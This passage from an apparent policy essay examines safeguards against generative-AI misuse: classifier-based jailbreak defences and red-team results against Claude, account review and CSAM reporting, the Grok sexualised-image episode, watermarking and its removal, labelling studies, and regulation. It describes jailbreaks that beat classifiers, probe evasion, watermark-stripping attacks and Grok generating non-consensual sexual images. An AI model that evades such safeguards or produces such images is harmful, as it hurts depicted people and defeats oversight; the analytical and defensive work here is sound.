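The final version uses 3.5% as much compute as the older classifiers. If the older ones still added about a quarter to the compute needed to run Claude, the new system adds roughly 1%. In a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, it flagged one query in 2,000. Some of those queries may have been genuine attempts to get help with weapons, so the share of innocent queries it would refuse is at most about 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had already cut refusals to 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before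 the new design.

The final version's safety gain is less certain. At the older system's failure rate, testers would have found about four serious failures in 198,000 attempts, and at either intermediate version's rate, about two. They found one, which is encouraging but could partly be luck. Expert testers outside the main programme also found methods that worked on every question against the two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

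In a separate test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, roughly 1.4% contained a harmful answer that a probe failed to flag. That share is low, but the attacks were recorded, and a live attacker can adapt. However, evasion tends to make the model less competent. One evasion method cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

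These results apply to weapons, where the topic itself is a warning sign. A classifier has much less evidence to use in detecting scams, because the request may look innocent.

### Reviewing accounts and reporting offenders

A provider can infer almost nothing from one warm letter to a widow, but it would have reason for suspicion if an account produced letters to forty widows in an afternoon, with the sender an engineer in some and a surgeon in others. Account review involves looking for patterns like this, repeated refusals, and groups of accounts that share a payment card. Musser expects providers to rely mainly on automated systems and spot checks. User behaviour is less informative than on a social network, because an AI model's users don't have friends and followers to analyse.

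Account review intrudes on privacy more than a classifier does. A classifier can check a prompt without keeping a record of it, but account review requires the provider to store something about past requests so that it can compare them with new ones. Staff may also need to read some conversations before they ban anyone, and many of these will turn out to be innocent.

When a provider finds misuse, it can suspend the account, revoke its access keys or block its network address. The user can open another account, so how well a ban works depends on the check at sign-up. US law also requires companies that become aware of suspected CSAM, online enticement of children or child sex trafficking on their services to report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline and passes reports on to the police.

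NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports in 2025 that had a connection to generative AI, but most were not about people using AI to make CSAM. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found possible CSAM in data for training AI models. These reports resulted from checks at the model layer, not from anyone's use of a chatbot, and they contained no information that could help the police find an offender or a victim. More than 182,000 reports, about 12% of the total, involved offenders who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it. Roughly 200,000 reports were in neither group.

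Even the 182,000 reports don't measure how common the crime is. One offender can prompt many reports, and the same picture can be reported many times. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025, AI-related or not, only 48% were unique. A company that doesn't look for such material will have little to report, and nobody reports what a stranger makes with a local model. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 sent any reports in 2025, and five of them sent over 75% of the companies' total. The totals also change with the law. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, which NCMEC links to a 2024 act that made reporting it compulsory.

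A report is useful only if the police can act on it. NCMEC lists twelve companies that didn't provide enough information to work out where the offence took place in more than half of their reports. The list includes Amazon AI Services and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, though NCMEC says both improved considerably in early 2026. A provider should therefore decide in advance what an investigator would need, such as the account details, the time and the file, and keep that information for flagged cases.

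### Grok before and after its limits

Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late 2025, users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the account would post the altered picture publicly. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, notes that simple, direct requests were enough.

Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The reporters used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of the total, or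 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and used a broader definition that included men and children. According to The Decoder, the group counted 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images from the period studied, this gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. Because the estimate for children is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

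*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes these as at least 23,000 CSAM images, but the data don't support such a definite claim. The group counted swimwear as sexualised, and some of the pictures may not meet a legal definition of CSAM.

On 8 January 2026, X restricted image generation on the network to paying users, though the separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Paying users could still generate the same kinds of images. The following week, X announced that nobody could use the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. DW reported that X was also blocking the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal. The new measures also included reporting to law enforcement accounts that sought sexualised images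 of minors, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*.

The best before-and-after comparison comes from AI Forensics. Between 25 December and 1 January, about half of the images in its sample showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. The total number of images had also fallen, so the number of revealing ones must have fallen by a larger proportion than their share did. But most of the decline happened before X announced the second set of limits, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the paywall from unannounced changes to Grok or from users losing interest.

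The limits also left other ways to get sexualised images from Grok. Conger and colleagues found that the account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's own app and website continued to make sexual content in private. After X announced the limits, nine reporters tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and found that it sometimes sexualised people even when the reporters said those people had not consented. Particle.news' summary of the tests, *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, reports that it did so for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, while systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests. Those refusals suggest that blocking such requests was technically feasible.

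European law had a similar gap. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, applied to X but not to Grok's own website and apps. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in December 2026.

Outsiders could count these images only because Grok posted them in public. If users had made the same images in the private app and sent them over WhatsApp, only xAI could have counted them. Regulators who rely on interface checks therefore need access to a provider's records, or outside testers who try the service themselves, as the Reuters reporters did.

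### When the user can switch to an open model

Tools for undressing people in photographs existed long before Grok, but Grok's output rose fourteenfold once a craze made the feature famous and anyone on X could use it with a one-line reply. Convenience evidently matters a great deal to casual users. Professional propagandists may be more willing to change tools. Musser's cost model estimates how far monitoring can deter them when they have an open-weight alternative.

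The model covers short social media posts. Staff earn *w* dollars an hour and write *L* posts an hour, so a handwritten post costs *w*/*L*. With a language model, they review drafts instead, and get through them α times as fast as they could write posts themselves. Each draft costs *IC* to generate, and a proportion *p* of the drafts are usable. A usable post then costs

(*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*) / *p*.

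Monitoring adds an average of *P*λ to the propagandist's cost for each draft. Here λ is the probability that the provider detects misuse with that draft, and *P* is the cost of the staff time needed to get back in with a new account after each detection.

| Quantity | Range in the model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *w*, hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Job adverts and reporting on Russian influence operations |
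| *L*, posts written per hour | 5 to 25 | Reporting on the same operations |
| α, speed of reviewing compared with writing | 2 to 10 | Studies of programmers using AI |
| *IC*, cost of generating a draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | AI companies' 2023 prices |
| *P*, cost of each detection | 0.5 to 2 hours' wages | An assumption that Musser calls perhaps generous |

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. A human-written post cost 44 cents on average. Using a hosted model with no monitoring, whose drafts were usable three-quarters of the time, reduced this to about 14 cents. Over 10 million posts, that saved about $3 million, with a wide 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

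If the only alternative is to go back to writing by hand, the provider has to detect about 4% of drafts before the propagandist gives up on the model. An open-weight model changes this. Let *p*₁ be the usable share of drafts from the hosted model and *p*₂ the share from the open one. The propagandist stays with the hosted model only while

*P*λ < (*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*p*₂.

The left side is the expected cost of detection per draft, and the right side is the value of the hosted model's better quality. If the open model is 90% as reliable, a detection rate of about 0.2% is enough to make the propagandist switch to it. Monitoring then adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign, or less than 2.5 cents a post. Better detection does not raise the cost further, because the propagandist has already switched to the open model.

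The cost model leaves out the expense of running networks of fake accounts, which may exceed the cost of writing. It also assumes that propagandists choose the cheapest method, and Musser doubts that they always do. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, apparently because their operators had used the monitored service and pasted in whatever it returned. Small operations also have a financial reason to stay with a monitored service. If fine-tuning an open model to match a hosted one with a 0.1% detection rate costs $600, switching saves money only after about 130,000 posts.

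Open models have improved a great deal since 2023. The Singapore Consensus estimates that they now trail closed models by a year at most, and a short political post does not need the most capable model. As *p*₂ approaches *p*₁, the right side of the inequality approaches zero, so even weak monitoring drives a cost-conscious propagandist to an open model while adding almost nothing to their costs. Cheaper computing matters less, because the reviewer's wages made up most of the cost of a draft in Musser's estimates.

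Removing the need for a reviewer would change the result more, because the wage term would drop out. With a generation cost of 1 cent and an open model 90% as reliable, the hosted model's advantage is worth only about a tenth of a cent per draft. At Musser's average penalty of $6.84, one detection in about 6,000 drafts would be enough to make the propagandist switch to the open model.

So interface monitoring is a weak defence against professional propaganda, though it still makes misuse harder for people who won't bother to switch to an open model. It should work better where no open model is good enough, which may be true for help with weapons or advanced hacking.

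### When the provider cannot read the prompts

Private inference prevents the provider from seeing how people use the model, even though it runs on a server. The model runs inside trusted hardware, a processor whose working memory even the machine's operators cannot read. Before sending a prompt, the user's device asks the server for an attestation, a statement signed with a key that the chip maker built into the processor. The attestation includes a fingerprint of the running software. The device compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved versions, which outside researchers can inspect, and sends the prompt only if it finds a match.

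If the fingerprint matches, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the protected software can read it, and sends it through a relay that another company runs. The relay receives the user's network address but can't decrypt the prompt. The provider receives the encrypted prompt without the address. Inside the hardware, the software decrypts the prompt, runs the model, encrypts the answer for the user and deletes its copies. Users still have to trust the chip maker and trust that someone has examined the published software.

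This rules out most account review and reporting, but not every check. The provider can still verify customers at sign-up and limit how many requests each may send. It can also run a classifier inside the protected hardware to refuse harmful requests without reporting them to anyone. But the provider then can't see which attacks get past the classifier or which innocent people it refuses, so the classifier is harder to improve.

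Under private inference, a provider also can't ban someone who keeps trying, so a patient attacker could continue undisturbed. Anthropic's testers found one serious failure in the final system, and it took them 30 hours. A provider that can see an account has a good chance of noticing 30 hours of attempts to get weapons advice.

### AI features inside encrypted chats

Messaging services now offer AI assistants that summarise conversations or suggest replies, which may require sending the content of encrypted messages to a model. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) sets out when such features are compatible with end-to-end encryption. The paper starts from the strict definition of end-to-end encryption, under which outsiders can learn nothing about a message's content, not even whether it contains a particular word.

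The first of their four recommendations is that nobody should use encrypted messages to train a shared model. The second is that AI features should process messages on the user's own device where possible. If processing happens elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use the content or anything derived from it, and the system should use the content only to fulfil that user's request. Private inference is an attempt to meet these conditions.

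The other two recommendations are that a service should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation, and that AI features should generally be off until a user turns them on. Consent is harder to get in a group, because a member who asks for a summary also hands over everyone else's messages.

The recommendations allow little misuse monitoring. If an assistant reported a flagged message to the provider, even without the text, the provider would learn something derived from its content. A refusal that only the user sees appears to be compatible with the recommendations, since nobody else learns anything.

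A standalone chatbot is different, because the company itself receives users' messages and usually hasn't promised that it can't read them. People still tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages. Knodel and colleagues list data breaches, government demands and prying employees among the dangers of readable messages, and stored chatbot conversations carry the same dangers. A reasonable compromise is for the company to check every request automatically, keep only the flagged ones for long, and have a person read those before it bans or reports anyone.

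Providers can also look for patterns without examining individuals. A program can summarise each conversation, remove names, group similar summaries and show staff only the groups that involve many accounts. This might reveal a new kind of scam early enough to update a filter, but it wouldn't identify the scammer. The program still has to read every conversation, so users depend on the company, or on trusted hardware, to keep everything else private.

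Another method protects individual answers by adding random noise to them. Suppose a provider wants to know how many users have asked its app to undress someone. Each user's device secretly flips a coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it reports yes or no according to a second flip. If a share *r* of devices report yes, the provider can estimate the true share as 2*r* − ½, but a yes from one device doesn't prove that its user made such a request. With a million devices, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.17 percentage points, which is too large to detect requests made by only one user in 10,000, or 0.01%. Adding noise only to the final total requires much less noise, but something has to collect the true answers first.

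Aggregate methods can therefore help a provider improve its filters, but they can't replace checks on individual requests or support a report to the police. Even a total is derived from content, so collecting one from encrypted chats would conflict with the strict definition Knodel and colleagues use.

A provider can offer some functions with more privacy than others. Translation and summaries are good candidates for private inference, because people use them on intimate material and their worst misuse is fairly mild. Editing photographs of real people is a poor candidate, because a single request can create CSAM and the provider may be the only outsider who could see it. A messaging service could offer private summaries of a class group's conversation without offering to alter the pictures in it.

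## Marking AI content so it can be recognised later

A provenance mark is a watermark or signed record that shows where a piece of content came from. The mark travels with the content, so recipients can check it even in an encrypted chat that the messaging service can't examine. For example, someone who receives a video of a politician promoting an investment scheme could check its origin without anyone monitoring the chat. The check fails if the tool that made the video added no mark, if the mark was lost on the way, or if the recipient has no detector.

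### Signed records and image watermarks

Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), is the main system of signed records. When an AI tool saves an image, it writes a short statement that it made the image, adds a hash of the image, and signs the result with a private key that only the tool's company holds. The signed statement goes into the file's metadata, alongside the pixels. A viewer's software verifies the signature against the company's public certificate, then hashes the image again and compares the two hashes. If anyone has changed the image or the statement, the check fails.

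A credential is hard to forge but easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways it can be stripped. Messaging apps often shrink photographs before sending them, which can also remove the credential. A picture without one might therefore be a genuine photograph or an AI image that somebody sent through a chat.

A watermark puts the signal in the pixels, where it can survive even if the metadata is removed. When Gowal, Bunel and colleagues published *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google had already used its SynthID watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames. These watermarks usually rely on two neural networks trained together. One makes tiny changes to a finished image, and the other learns to recognise those changes after simulated damage such as cropping or compression.

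In tests by Gowal and colleagues, a version of SynthID for partner companies withstood common image changes at least as well as the best rival methods. Deliberate attacks are much harder to withstand. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked several watermarks without access to their detectors and reduced the best detection rate to 43%. In a 2024 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks with almost no loss of image quality. These attacks were mostly on watermarks from academic research, so they don't show how often an attack on SynthID would succeed. But a watermark is clearly better at catching people who forward a picture without thinking than people who want to hide its origin.

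In both systems, separate software adds the mark after the model has made the image. A developer can instead train the mark into the model's weights, as Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) did in *The Stable Signature*. They first trained a detector to recognise a hidden pattern, then fine-tuned the last part of an image model, which turns its internal representation into pixels, until every image it produced contained that pattern. The detector identified over 90% of images cropped to a tenth of their content, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million.

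### Hiding a signal in the choice of words

An ordinary text message has no pixels or metadata, so any mark has to be in the words. A language model estimates how likely each possible next token is, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". A text watermark uses a secret key to make choices like this.

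Google's Gemini and newer Claude models use versions of a method called SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a small tournament. In the simplest version, the key and the preceding few words give every possible token a value of 0 or 1, as if by flipping a coin. The model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities, and the one with the higher value wins, with ties settled at random. Since the values change with the preceding words, "grey" wins in some sentences and "overcast" in others. Averaged over all the ways the values could be assigned, each token is as likely as it would have been without the watermark.

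If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner has a value of 1 three-quarters of the time. If the model draws the same token twice, this falls to half. So if *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, the expected share of winners with a value of 1 is

½ + ¼(1 − Σ*p*ᵢ²).

When two words are equally likely, this share is 62.5%. When the model is 99% sure of the next token, as it often is in computer code, the share is only about 50.5%.

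To test a passage, someone with the key works out the values again and counts how many of its *T* tokens have a value of 1. Call this number *G*. In text written without the key, *G* should be about half of *T*. The test statistic measures how far it is above half, in standard deviations:

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4).

Suppose 120 of 200 tokens have a value of 1. Then *z* = 20/7.07 = 2.83, a score that unmarked text would reach only about once in 400 tries. The same 60% share gives a *z* of 1.41 in a 50-token message, which happens by chance about one time in ten, and 4.0 in a 400-token passage, which happens less than once in 20,000 tries. A detector that allows 1% false alarms flags scores above about 2.33, so it would flag the two longer passages but not the short message.

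Real systems use more rounds per token, and their performance depends on how much choice the model had in picking each token. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector caught 39% of watermarked passages with 200 tokens (about 150 words) and 56% to 59% of those with 400 tokens. On code it did little better than guessing, and at least a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The detector scored passages by a simple average, and a trained one might do better.

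The watermark did little harm to output quality. Nemecek and colleagues found that it changed the quality of prose no more than a different set of random draws did. With the watermark, one model's programs passed their tests 3.1 percentage points less often, while the other's showed no measurable loss. Outsiders can't repeat this comparison on Claude or Gemini because neither Anthropic nor Google has released matching answers with and without the watermark.

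Light editing leaves much of the signal in place. Paraphrasing with another model weakens it greatly, and translation destroyed it in the research that Nemecek and colleagues reviewed. A scammer who rewrites a hosted model's letter with a local model can therefore remove most of the evidence.

An honest writer may also leave a watermark without meaning to. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press office could mark its own announcement as AI-made by having Claude clean it up. Anthropic replies that light proofreading usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detected, but it confirms that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. A positive result is evidence that Claude handled the text, and readers who treat it as evidence of deception will misjudge many people who only used Claude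 to translate.

### When the user controls the model

A person who runs a model locally also controls the software that picks each token or saves each image, so they can leave out the marking step. Stable Diffusion, for example, adds an invisible watermark by default, but *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt) reports that people who make AI-generated CSAM commonly remove it. Signed records could also be forged, because a program that signs images on the user's computer needs the private key, which someone could extract and use to sign anything.

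Training the mark into the weights removes the need for a separate marking step, which someone could leave out, but the mark has to survive changes to the weights. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained models to produce watermarked text without special software. The models lost this ability after fine-tuning on ordinary text. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) surveyed and tested the available methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* and concluded that they were not durable under common changes, such as fine-tuning, merging two models or compressing the weights. People make these changes for innocent reasons, so a mark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

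A default mark in an open-weight model is still worth having, since many users never change the defaults. But it can't be the main protection against someone with a reason to remove it, and it doesn't affect unmarked models people have already downloaded.

### Who adds marks, and who shows them

Until recently, most companies didn't add adequate marks even when they controlled the servers. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), a study of 50 widely used image generators, found that 38% had adequate watermarking and 8% had adequate deepfake labelling.

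Platforms then failed to show many of the marks that did exist. In 2025 Indicator posted 516 pieces of AI-generated content on large social networks, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. That October, the Washington Post uploaded a fake video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to find out.

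These tests came before the EU's marking duty took effect in August 2026, so the figures for generators have probably improved. The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the provider section of a voluntary code on how to comply, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Stability AI and xAI are not on the list, although the legal duty applies whether or not a company signs.

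Even a mark that survives is of little use to recipients who can't read it. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed credential with a free tool. But Anthropic offers its text-watermark detector only to selected organisations, such as regulators, the police, news media and researchers, so an ordinary person with a suspicious message can't use it. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) permits this restriction because detection results for text can mislead people, but it requires image detectors to be open to the public if the public may see the images.

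Each company also has its own keys, so a recipient who doesn't know which model made something may have to try many detectors. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They could build a shared detector, for instance, or put a readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

Checking whether a private message is AI-generated can reveal its contents, because the recipient may have to upload it to the company that runs the detector. Bontcheva and colleagues would require that company to delete the content straight after the check. They also encourage detectors that need only data derived from the content, provided nobody can recover the content's meaning from that data.

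Checking signed credentials would protect users' privacy much better than uploading pictures to a detector. A messaging app could preserve the credential when it shrinks a photograph, and the recipient's app could verify it and display a label without telling the messaging company anything. Shrinking changes the image's hash, so the sender's app would have to sign a new record that refers to the original one. An encrypted service could do all this without reading anyone's messages.

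### What people do with a label

People are poor at recognising AI content unaided, so a label gives them new information. Its effect on their beliefs depends on what they are judging. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, ran experiments with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

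In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that shift or people's intention to share the messages.

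The two results are compatible because readers have to trust the source of a factual headline, whereas the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. A label should therefore help more against a fake video of an event than against propaganda made up of opinions.

Labelling some content can also make people trust the rest too much. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines. Participants rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than a comparison group that saw no warnings did. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, when people were asked which headlines they would consider sharing. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared.

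That study tested fact-checking warnings, not AI labels, but the same mistake would be harmful here. If hosted models mark their output and local models don't, people who make deceptive images locally may benefit from the trust that labels create. An app that displays marks should therefore show "origin unknown" on unmarked pictures.

Labels do much less against sexual images, which can humiliate someone even when viewers know they are fake. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt describe a case in which Beverly Hills pupils made and shared fake nudes of 16 classmates. The culprits had good reason not to disclose that the images were fake, and a label could at best have reduced the damage to the victims' reputations.

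Marks can help investigators decide which cases are most urgent, since a photograph of real abuse may show a child who needs rescuing. However, an abuser could put a false AI mark on a real photograph to make the case seem less urgent. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt therefore want marks that are hard to insert as well as hard to remove, and investigators shouldn't drop a case because of a mark alone.

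### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to make their output detectable as AI-made. An amendment that year gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that this deadline has passed and that violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate duty requires organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it.

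Under the EU code, companies should generally give images, audio and video both a signed record and a watermark. Ordinary text needs only a watermark, and texts of up to 200 tokens need none. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Bontcheva has defended this limit by arguing that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. But most chat messages and social media posts are shorter than 200 tokens, so the code exempts much of the text that scammers and propagandists send.

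The code also became less demanding for open-weight models while Bontcheva and colleagues were writing it. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the December 2025 draft suggested that developers build marks into the weights during training. The final version only encourages model developers to add watermarks at the model level. For models under open-source licences, the documentation need only advise users against removing metadata marks.

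| Law | What it requires | Open-weight models | Private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio, video and text | Covers open-source systems; less clear for weights published alone | No duty on services that only transmit content |
| California AI Transparency Act | Hidden marks on images, video and audio, and a free detector, from providers with over 1 million monthly users | From 2027, hosting sites must not knowingly offer systems that don't mark output | From 2027, large platforms must show provenance data; this includes "mass messaging" platforms, but its reach into encrypted chats is unclear |
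| China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden metadata | Duties fall mainly on online services, not on a person running a local model | Platforms must check metadata, which an encrypted service's servers cannot read |

The uncertainty about open weights in Europe comes from the difference between a model and a system. Conventus Law notes that the draft guidelines on Article 50 apply the article in full to open-source systems, but Addleshaw Goddard points out that the article doesn't explicitly cover general-purpose models. A company that builds an image app on downloaded weights has to mark its output, while a developer that publishes only the weights may not have to. A person who uses a model for purely personal purposes is generally exempt from the disclosure duty, but this narrow exemption doesn't protect someone who shares a deepfake of a local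 mayor to attack the mayor's policies.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude companies that only transmit other people's content from the duties on users of AI, but strongly encourage these companies to preserve marks. A messaging service such as WhatsApp can therefore discard a credential without breaking Article 50.

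For fake nudes and CSAM, the EU relies on a ban rather than marks. The December 2026 ban covers AI systems built to make them and, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems that foreseeably produce such images because their providers failed to take reasonable precautions. If users bypass those precautions, the corrections expected of the provider depend partly on whether it released the system openly.

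### Marking the tool without marking the user

A mark showing which company's model generated an image reveals little about the person who used the model. A mark that identifies the customer is much more dangerous. Suppose a dissident uses a hosted model to translate a leaflet and sends it to friends over an encrypted service. If the police seize one friend's phone, they could take the leaflet to the model's provider and demand the customer's name. Encryption would not prevent this. A journalist's source would face the same danger.

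A watermark can carry an account number as a hidden message. A company can also identify a customer without a hidden message, by giving each customer a different key and checking which one matches the text. Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test can distinguish a single shared key from a separate key for each customer, so only an independent audit of the keys could confirm Anthropic's claim.

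Records can expose people even if the mark is anonymous. China's rules let a service leave off the visible label at a user's request, but the service must then keep records about that user for at least six months. The EU code allows companies to log their models' output as an extra way of recognising it later. The code requires companies to limit how long they keep the logs, but a log tied to accounts would still let a company trace a leaflet to its author.

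Marks that identify users would help the police in some cases, including fake nudes made by schoolboys. However, classmates often know who first sent a picture, and a hosted app may already have account records that the police can request. A careful criminal can use a local model and leave no mark. The marks would therefore add information mostly about people who hadn't thought to hide, including many dissidents and sources as well as careless offenders.

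Providers should use the same key for all customers, let an outside auditor verify this, and keep names and account numbers out of metadata unless the user asks to include them. Photographers need similar protection, because cameras can also attach signed credentials, which may contain details that help identify who took a picture. A witness to police violence may have good reason to remove the credential before sharing a photograph, and an app that treated every unmarked picture as probably fake would discredit that evidence.

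## Limiting where models and abuse apps are hosted, sold and advertised

When someone generates an image on a home computer and sends it over an encrypted chat, no company sees the image. But that person had to get the model or app from a supplier, and suppliers want strangers to find their tools. They post models on public websites, put apps in stores, buy advertisements and take card payments. The companies that run these services can therefore restrict access to a tool without knowing what any customer did with it.

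| Company | What it can do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model hosting site | Test uploads, delete models, ban uploaders | What the model does and which account posted it |
| App store | Reject or remove an app, close the developer's account | What the app does and who made it |
| Advertising network or search engine | Refuse advertisements, drop links | What the advertiser or site offers |
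| Payment company | Stop handling a seller's payments | What the seller offers |
| Cloud host or sign-in service | End its contract with the site | What the site offers |

None of these steps requires the names of the tool's users, although app stores and payment companies already have many of those names.

### Models made to depict one person

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured part of this supply from public listings, without generating any pictures. The listings were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and Hugging Face, a much larger host for AI models of all kinds.

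Most of the models they found were LoRA adapters, small add-on files that teach an existing image model something new, such as one woman's face. Training an adapter leaves the original model's weights unchanged, so it takes little computing power. According to online guides, a person can train one in as little as 15 minutes with about 20 photographs and a good home computer.

On Civitai, uploaders label their own models. The researchers found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Not all the people depicted were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

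They searched both sites for versions of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, dropped the rarely downloaded ones and sorted the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,080 were for making pictures of an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. Fewer than 200 were on Hugging Face.

These figures don't measure how many sexual images people made. One person may download many models, and some people wanted a non-sexual portrait of a film star. Uploaders labelled 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the site judged a model mainly by the sample pictures beside it, so a model could stay up if its samples were tame. The count also excludes models that people trade privately.

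One account had posted 975 of the celebrity models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted just one. Banning the busiest accounts would remove many models, at least until their owners opened new accounts. Taking away uploaders' earnings would probably achieve little, because all the celebrity models had earned only about $1,500 in total tips.

Civitai enforced its rules on children much better. The researchers found no models for making realistic pictures of minors, and the company reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. Both the researchers and the company could have missed a model with an innocent name, but the contrast suggests that the site could have done more about models of adult women.

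*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a small number of models, including the open-weight Wan 2 series, account for a disproportionate share of the sexual AI video online. It also reports that people get altered versions of Wan largely from a few hosting sites, including Civitai. A rule at those sites could therefore affect much of the supply.

### What people asked a decoy to do

Hugging Face also lets people run models in a web browser, through small applications called Spaces. A Space makes an open-weight model as easy to use as a commercial app, and it lets the host block requests. *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), examined whether anyone was blocking them.

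They took the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. The researchers then asked the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph. Seven of the nine did so at the first plain request.

To find out what real users wanted, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces. These looked like ordinary editors and displayed a warning not to submit personal information, but returned an error message to every request. Over a week, the researchers collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A second AI model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

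It classed 73% of the submissions as sexual. Of these, 83% were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% (about 50) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% involved a recognisable person, so most targets were not celebrities, though some of the uploaded pictures may already have been AI-generated.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual content. But the figure could also be too high, because a user who gets an error message may reword the request and try again. The researchers deliberately kept no account details that would show how many people made the 1,081 submissions. The figure is better evidence that an editor without safeguards attracts a lot of abuse than of what a typical Hugging Face user does.

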